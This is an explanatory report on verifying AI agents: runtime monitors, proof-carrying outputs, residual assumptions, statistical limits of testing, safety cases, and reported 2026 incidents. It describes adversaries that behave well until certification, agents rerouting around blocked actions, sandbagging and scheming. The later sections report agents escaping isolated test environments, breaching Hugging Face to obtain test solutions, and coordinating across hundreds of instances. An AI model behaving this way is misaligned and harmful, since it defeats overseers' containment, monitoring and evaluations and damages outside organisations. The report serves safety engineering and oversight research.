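Telecom tasks on DTap rarely require agents to change anything, so the read-only limit did not hurt their performance there. Elsewhere, the agents were safer largely because they could do so little. A fairer test would let them make the changes their tasks require.

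Blocking also changes what an agent does next. When Ray ran 389 tasks with and without the strict judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but five succeeded only with it. For the lenient judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Recordings can't show this effect because the recorded agent never reacts to a refusal.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found a more extreme case. A monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has replicated that study, and LeanGuard's small loss on a later version of the same benchmark suggests that such a large loss is avoidable. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest rating for certainty. They rated the study of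 AgentSpec, a language in which engineers write each rule as a trigger, a condition and a response, as moderately reliable. Studies with that rating have passed peer review but use selected test cases in a few areas.

LeanGuard can also look for a permitted version of a blocked call. If an agent with a budget of 100 has spent 60 and proposes to spend another 70, LeanGuard can suggest 40 and prove that the rules allow it. In a replay of recorded refusals, the search repaired 88 of the 252 calls that had failed because of a wrong value, typically in 2 milliseconds. The agents never received these suggestions, so nobody knows yet how much they would help.

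### Treating the model as an adversary

A monitor's guarantee is strongest if it assumes nothing about the model. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) takes this approach to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. Each skill declares a list of capabilities, such as reading files or contacting certain websites. The claim to prove is capability containment, which means that the skill never uses a capability outside its list. Metere lets the model propose any call, as if an attacker controlled the model, and has a gate reject every call that needs an undeclared capability.

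The gate doesn't control what a script does once it is running, so a second program reads the scripts in advance and works out every effect they could have. In Metere's example, a script that summarises web pages turned out to write to a cache folder that its list didn't mention. The skill comes with the results of these checks, but the agent's software repeats the checks when it loads the skill instead of trusting the supplier.

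If all this works, a skill that declares only web search can't pay anyone, even if a planted instruction tells it to. But containment limits only which tools an agent uses, so an agent with permission to pay can still pay the wrong person. Metere also argues that a skill with *n* capabilities can leak at most log₂(*n* + 1) bits per call, or about 1.6 bits for two capabilities. This bound counts only the choice of capability and omits the content of the call, which also reaches the outside world. One web search can contain an entire password.

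Metere's theorem has two further weaknesses. His definition of containment counts refused requests as well as executed ones, and no gate can prevent a model from making requests, so the result holds only for calls that run. The theorem also requires a script analysis that never misses an effect, but the published software searches for known text patterns and can miss an operation written in an unusual way.

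### Outputs that come with a proof

Some outputs can carry their own evidence. Suppose a model states that the greatest common divisor of 210 and 165 is 15, and adds that

210 = 14 × 15, 165 = 11 × 15 and 15 = 4 × 210 − 5 × 165.

The first two equations show that 15 divides both numbers. The third shows that any number that divides both must also divide 15, so no common divisor is larger. A reader can check this by hand without knowing anything about the model.

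Developers train a self-proving model to prove to a checker that its answers are correct. In the general form, the checker can also ask the model random questions before accepting an answer. The checker protects against wrong answers on every input, apart from a tiny chance of error if the questions are random. Only testing can establish how often the model produces a proof that the checker accepts. When the model fails to do so, the user has no certified answer and needs another way to proceed.

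Programs can come with proofs too, but a proof shows only that the program meets its specification, which may not match what was asked for. Suppose an AI system must deliver a sorting program with a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and proving so is trivial. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Few real tasks can be specified so briefly. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, language models translated ordinary instructions into formal versions, and only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of these kept the original meaning.

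*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) attaches certificates to the steps around a language model instead of the model itself. Lean checks conditions that must hold before and after each agent action. In a test with a small file system, this blocked 67 per cent of planted unsafe actions and no legitimate deletions, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28 per cent of the unsafe actions. The method missed its target of 95 per cent because the conditions left out some kinds of harm, so a third of the unsafe actions went through with valid certificates. The missing clauses could be identified from the log.

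Another of Koomullil's certificates covers answers based on retrieved documents. It can prove, for example, that the documents support exactly 82.3 per cent of an answer, weighted by importance. The proof covers only the arithmetic, since another model determines whether a document supports a claim. A high score can also hide a serious error. In his example, 95 per cent of a medical recommendation is supported, but the drug's label contradicts the claim that the drug is suitable given the patient's poor kidney function. The system therefore also adds up the contradicted claims and withholds an answer that has too many. In a test on general-knowledge questions, it caught every planted contradiction and wrongly withheld 6.4 per cent of sound answers.

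### Harm that passes the monitor

A monitor that checks tool calls does not stop harm in the agent's replies to the user. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service and travel tests, attacks that work only through the reply succeeded in 41.0 per cent of runs without LeanGuard and 30.2 per cent with it. Some medical attacks, such as getting the agent to ignore a patient's allergies, also need no tool. Metere's gate has the same gap, because a model can reveal a secret in an ordinary message without using any capability.

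Other effects are hard to predict from the call. A general command to the operating system can do almost anything, so LeanGuard refuses such commands, even though some are safe. The world can also change between the check and the action. For example, an agent may get permission to overwrite a draft, but somebody replaces the draft with the final contract before the agent acts. LeanGuard reduces this risk by tying each approval to a snapshot of the relevant data, but this works only for data in the snapshot.

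Rules also leave out actions that nobody thought of as dangerous. In 136 of the 483 STAC attacks, the final step, such as changing a calendar or a spam filter, fell outside Kekatos and colleagues' five categories.

Preventing harm that builds up over several permitted actions requires a rule about the whole history of actions. If the limit is £1,000 per payment, an agent can send £9,000 to an attacker in ten payments of £900. A daily limit on the total sent to each recipient prevents this, unless the attacker uses ten accounts. A daily limit across all recipients prevents that too, but it must be high enough to cover payroll, or the company can't pay all its staff on the same day. If each conversation has its own monitor that keeps a separate total, the attacker can get around the limit by spreading the payments over ten conversations.

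## Stating and bounding what remains unproved after deployment

A monitor that enforces a daily payment limit can have a complete proof and still fail to protect the company's money. The proof assumes that every payment passes through the monitor, and somebody may later give the agent a second route to the bank. All the proofs described so far rest on unproved assumptions like this one, called residual claims. Engineers can't eliminate them before deployment, but they can write them down, decide in advance what evidence would refute each one, and keep looking for that evidence while the system is in use.

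### Five claims to watch

The table lists five common residual claims and applies them to the proof that the learned motorway controller always keeps a gap of 35 metres.

| Residual claim | For the car | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The specification captures the harm | Nobody gets hurt as long as the gap never closes | Hard braking injures a passenger while the gap stays open |
| The model of the surroundings is right | The car in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s² | One recorded stop at 9 m/s² |
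| The system stays in its operating domain | The controller drives only on dry motorways | The wipers come on while the controller is driving |
| Isolation holds | Only the controller can command the brakes | The brake log contains a command that the controller never sent |
| Nothing has changed since the proof | The car runs the network that the verifier examined | The installed file's digital fingerprint differs from the one on record |

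The compiler, the proof checker and the rest of the trusted base add further claims. Critics of world models consider the claim in the second row the hardest to support.

A program can check the last claim every time the car starts, but the fingerprint covers only the car's own files. If other manufacturers fit stronger brakes, the second claim becomes false and the fingerprint stays the same.

Engineers can discover that a model is wrong before it causes any harm. The drone's next position is modelled as 0.5*x* + *w*, and it is proved to stay within 0.8 metres of its line if no push *w* exceeds 0.3. If the log shows it moving from 0.2 to 0.45, the push was 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35, so the assumption is false and the proof no longer applies, even though the drone is well inside its band. An engineer who records only whether the drone stays in the band would miss this. The calculation needs accurate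 positions, since a 5-centimetre error in the second reading could account for the whole excess.

People usually discover mistakes in the specification later, through an injury or a complaint. Isolation failures leave traces outside the system, so someone has to look for them there.

### What a clean record can bound

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

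(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n* for large *n*.

So 300 trials without a failure support a limit of about 1 per cent.

A common target for catastrophic failures in airliners is one per billion flight hours. To support that rate, a single machine would have to run for 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years, without a failure. A thousand machines running at once would need 342 years. If one failure occurred during the test, the required total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

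Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing cannot establish rates this low. They also examined the popular workaround of running several separately written programs and relying on them not to fail together. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if one in a thousand of the first program's failures also affects the second, both fail together once in 100 million hours, which is a hundred times as often. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low rates.

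Cars have a less demanding target because human drivers are the usual comparison. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the software changes during that time, someone also has to argue that the earlier miles are still evidence about the new version.

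These limits hold only if the trials are independent, future conditions resemble those of the test, and somebody notices every failure. An engineer who runs a thousand test drives in one dry week learns little about how the car will perform in winter.

If the proof is valid and the list of residual claims is complete, harm can occur only when at least one of those claims fails, so the engineer has to measure how often each claim fails. The probability of harm in any hour is at most the sum of the probabilities that each claim fails in that hour. For example, if there are five claims and each has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the probability of harm in that hour is at most 1 in 2,000.

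The proof doesn't shorten the observation, because showing that an assumption fails less than once in a billion hours also takes 3 billion hours. But some of those hours can come from cars the controller has never driven, since any car with a recorder can supply data on how hard cars brake. These data remain useful when the engineer retrains the controller, whereas test miles describe only the version that drove them.

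### An adversary who waits for the certificate

Statistical limits also fail if someone makes the system behave well during the test and badly afterwards. Some car makers did this with software that cut exhaust emissions only under test conditions. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) calculates how much damage such an adversary can do.

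Singh's adversary can interfere with a system, for example by altering the information a robot's planner receives. It does nothing until the evaluator has certified the system. The evaluator therefore sees exactly what an untouched system would have produced, and issues the certificate at the same trial, *S*₀. From the next trial onwards, the adversary interferes every time, and each trial then fails with probability *v*. The expected number of failures after certification, up to trial *n*, is

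*v* · E[(*n* − *S*₀)₊],

where E is the average and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. If certification always comes at trial 10, *n* is 40 and *v* is 0.9, the adversary causes an average of 0.9 × 30 = 27 failures.

Testing for longer reduces this number if the system has a fixed total life. It doesn't help if the certificate permits a fixed number of uses, *H*, whenever it arrives. Let *p* be the failure rate without interference, and suppose the evaluator certifies at least a share 1 − γ of untouched systems. The adversary can then cause at least

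*H*(*v* − *p*)(1 − γ)

extra failures on average. With 1,000 uses, failure rates of 50 per cent with interference and 1 per cent without, and a test that 95 per cent of untouched systems pass, that comes to about 466. A different statistical test can't lower this figure unless it also rejects more untouched systems.

Greater precision also requires many more trials. In one of Singh's simulated robot tasks, the reference failure rate is 45 per cent. Ruling out a rate of 46 per cent would take about 22,900 trials on average, while his experiments allowed 40. The extra trials would support a stronger claim about the test period, when the adversary is still doing nothing.

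The result depends on several conditions:

- The evaluator judges the system only by its behaviour.
- While the adversary waits, the behaviour has exactly the same statistical pattern as that of an untouched system. A matching failure rate alone is not enough.
- The adversary learns of the certificate before its next move and keeps its access afterwards.
- Nobody inspects the later trials or withdraws the certificate.

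A proof about all possible behaviour doesn't meet the first condition. The drone's certificate covers every sequence of pushes up to 0.3 metres, including a wind that stays calm for a year and then pushes the drone the full 0.3 metres. But if that limit comes from a year of wind records, an adversary who can control the wind can wait until the recording ends and then exceed it.

Singh tested the effect on software agents that handle simulated banking tasks. He took 48 agents that had just passed their assessment and ran each through four further tasks twice from the same point, once with interference and once without. The agents broke security rules in 96 of 192 tasks with interference and in none of 191 without it, where the remaining task timed out. Even if the timeout counts as a violation, interference added an average of 1.98 violations per four tasks.

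In Singh's simulation of cooperating robots, 34 of 36 episodes after certification contained commands that brought the robots too close together, though Singh did not measure actual contact. The certificate required only three clean episodes and excluded only failure rates of 88 per cent or more. Singh describes this as a diagnostic setting, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but provides little evidence about how easily an unsafe system would pass a demanding assessment.

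An adversary may not even need to see the certificate. In another experiment, Singh instructed a language model to cause violations and gave it only noisy hints, which read "review" 80 per cent of the time during assessment and 20 per cent of the time afterwards. The model's average estimate of the probability that assessment was over rose from 7 per cent before certification to 74 per cent afterwards. With coin flips in place of the hints, it rose from 14 to 49 per cent. The hints also raised violations from 1.41 to 2.07 per eight tasks. That increase is less certain because some runs had no clear outcome, and if they are counted in the least favourable way, the difference could be due to chance.

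### Withdrawing the certificate

As a remedy, Singh studies continued monitoring with the power to stop the system. His monitor compares the failures so far with a tolerated rate *p*₀ and shuts the system down permanently when the evidence of a higher rate is strong enough. It tests against many higher rates at once, because a monitor designed for only one of them can miss a steady attack at a lower rate.

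For *H* tasks, where *H* is at least 8, the number of failures above the tolerated level never exceeds

√(½*H*(ln(*H*/α) + ε)) + 1, with ε = (1 − *p*₀)/(4*p*₀),

whatever the adversary does and even if it can see the monitor's calculations. Here α limits the chance of stopping an untouched system whose failure rate stays at or below *p*₀. If *p*₀ is 0.225 and α is 0.05, the limit is about 22 excess failures in 100 tasks and 257 in 10,000. As a share of all tasks, it falls from 22 to 2.6 per cent.

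Singh also ran this monitor on the banking agents, in 48 deployments of 24 tasks each. Average violations fell from 12 to 3.81 per deployment, and the monitor raised no alarm in the 48 deployments without interference. But it stopped the attacked agents after about 12 tasks on average. Violations per completed task fell only from 50 to about 31 per cent, so much of the improvement came from the agents completing fewer tasks.

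This kind of monitoring can limit losses that a bank can refund. It can't support a claim that a failure will never happen, because it relies on failures that have already happened. The method also needs a trustworthy record of every outcome. Singh's paper is a single-author preprint, and he has not released its code or detailed records.

### Recording doubts in a safety case

Engineers combine proofs, tests and assumptions in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). In a 2024 outline of such arguments for AI, Anthropic called a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible" and suggested aiming for a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

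Part of a safety case for the motorway car might look like this. The last column lists defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step or its evidence.

| Step in the argument | Support | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The controller keeps the gap if the assumptions hold | Machine-checked proof | The installed program rounds numbers differently |
| Cars in front brake at no more than 8 m/s² | Braking records from other cars | The records include few sports cars |
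| The controller hands over when the road is wet | Tests on a wet track | The rain sensor can't detect water left after the rain stops |
| Nobody else commands the brakes | Design review and attempted break-ins | A garage's diagnostic tool can also send commands |

The proof supports only the first row. The other steps rest on weaker evidence. The engineers have to answer each defeater, change the design, or explain why they accept the remaining risk.

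Engineers often record defeaters poorly. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and draws up 16 criteria for documenting defeaters. Its example is the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, with the defeater "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". A card for this defeater would record who raised it and why, which part of the system it affects, how the engineers responded, what risk remains and which events should reopen the question. For the drone in the earlier example, any calculated push above 0.3 metres could be such an event. Gohar and colleagues have applied the cards to two systems, but have not yet tested whether other engineers find more faults when they use them.

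### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming is when an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six outsiders examined the safety case, each working about one day a week for three months.

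The core of DeepMind's argument is short:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore, it cannot cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

The conclusion follows from the first two steps, so the dispute is about whether they are true.

DeepMind argued that a model would need stealth by comparing it with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers looked for cases in which people caused severe harm without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a bad software release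 at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and both events were accidents. But the CrowdStrike case still refutes the general claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. It suggests that a misaligned model might need to get only one bad change past the usual checks to cause such harm.

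The second step relies on tests of stealth and situational awareness. The reviewers judged that the results moderately support the claim that the model lacked these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it would lack them in deployment. The case also doesn't prove that the model wasn't sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). A model that hides an ability can produce the same test results as one that lacks it, just as Singh's adversary looks like an untouched system until certification.

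The published case also leaves its scope unclear. It doesn't define "severe harm" or state whether "the model" includes tools, long-term memory and the software around it. It covers "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind alone or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who maintain Android, Chrome and Search.

DeepMind expected the case to remain valid for the model's immediate successors over about four months. The reviewers object that the case specifies no measurable sign that it has expired, even though developers are working to improve some of the abilities it assumes the model lacks. One of these is situational awareness, which makes a model more useful. The reviewers want every such case to name the events that require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in test scores or access to new tools.

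Their standard may be stricter than DeepMind intended, because they judged the case as support for a deployment decision without being able to establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or published it as research. To counter the bias of people who defend their own work, they also deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe. They praise DeepMind for stating the argument clearly and listing some defeaters itself, and attribute the gaps to the state of the field. Their findings show that the published argument can't justify a high-risk deployment, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

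In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out that developers of the most advanced models don't give companies that build products on them a safety case for the model as a component. A robot maker that uses such a model to write code therefore has no documented guarantee to build on. They also warn that AI-written safety cases can look coherent even when nobody at the company understands the argument.

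### Isolation failures in 2026

Several safety arguments in 2026 depended on isolation that failed. In July, OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities in an environment where they were not permitted to access the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the models exploited an unknown flaw in an internal service to reach the internet, then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained solutions to the test.

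The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. So checking each agent separately would have relied on a second false assumption.

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its isolation had failed. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to the technical report it published in August.

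Anthropic's case involved a more ordinary mistake. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Isolation therefore involves two residual claims, that the design blocks every route out and that somebody has set it up as designed, and a proof about the design supports only the first.

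In a July post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI also reported that it had paused internal deployment of a new model after several failures in everyday use. It turned these failures into new tests and recommended that evaluations match real use in both the kind and length of task.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI tightened isolation and extended its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new rules. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert is about a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

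OpenAI later replayed the July incident through the improved system. According to the Tribune, the company claims the system would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. This is fairly weak evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI built the system after studying this one.

A second incident, in September, provides a better test. A model again reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. Detection was much faster than in July, but the isolation claim failed again despite two months of work on it. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days.

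### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 29 September, OpenAI proposed that developers write a safety case before starting a large run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The timing matters because the model in the September incident escaped before deployment.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run would be accountable for the safety case and any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would stop automatically.

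The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the three parts of the argument as alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers can use several of the measures to find evidence against claims that remain unproved. They would have recent versions of the model attack the sandbox to find gaps in it, and store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them. They would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set a level at which the run must stop. That addresses the concern about sandbagging, provided the developers can detect when a model recognises a test.

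The guidelines cover only training, not use of the finished model. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

By November, OpenAI had begun to use several safeguards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that a model must pass a safety review before each move from research to internal use and then to public release. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and it combines sandboxes with other protections because the July breach showed that sandboxes alone were not enough. But several layers give much better protection than one only if they don't share a weakness. Butler and Finelli questioned the same assumption for separately written programs.

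InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have since proposed requiring companies to show adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross an agreed level of capability. This would provide a measurable trigger for renewing evidence, which the DeepMind case lacked. OpenAI suggests defining the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without triggering a new assessment. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the levels.

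### The legal duty to keep monitoring

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up a post-market monitoring system in proportion to the risks. They must collect and analyse data on how the AI system performs throughout its lifetime and use this data to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

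A provider could build its monitoring plan around the residual claims. For the motorway car, it would collect data on how hard other cars brake and how often the controller drives in the wet, as well as on crashes. Article 72 doesn't require this, and a provider could comply while leaving some of a proof's assumptions unmonitored. Singh cites the article as an example of continuing oversight, but adds that meeting his statistical conditions doesn't establish legal compliance.

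The article also applies only to high-risk systems that are on the market or in service, so it doesn't cover a developer's internal tests, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.
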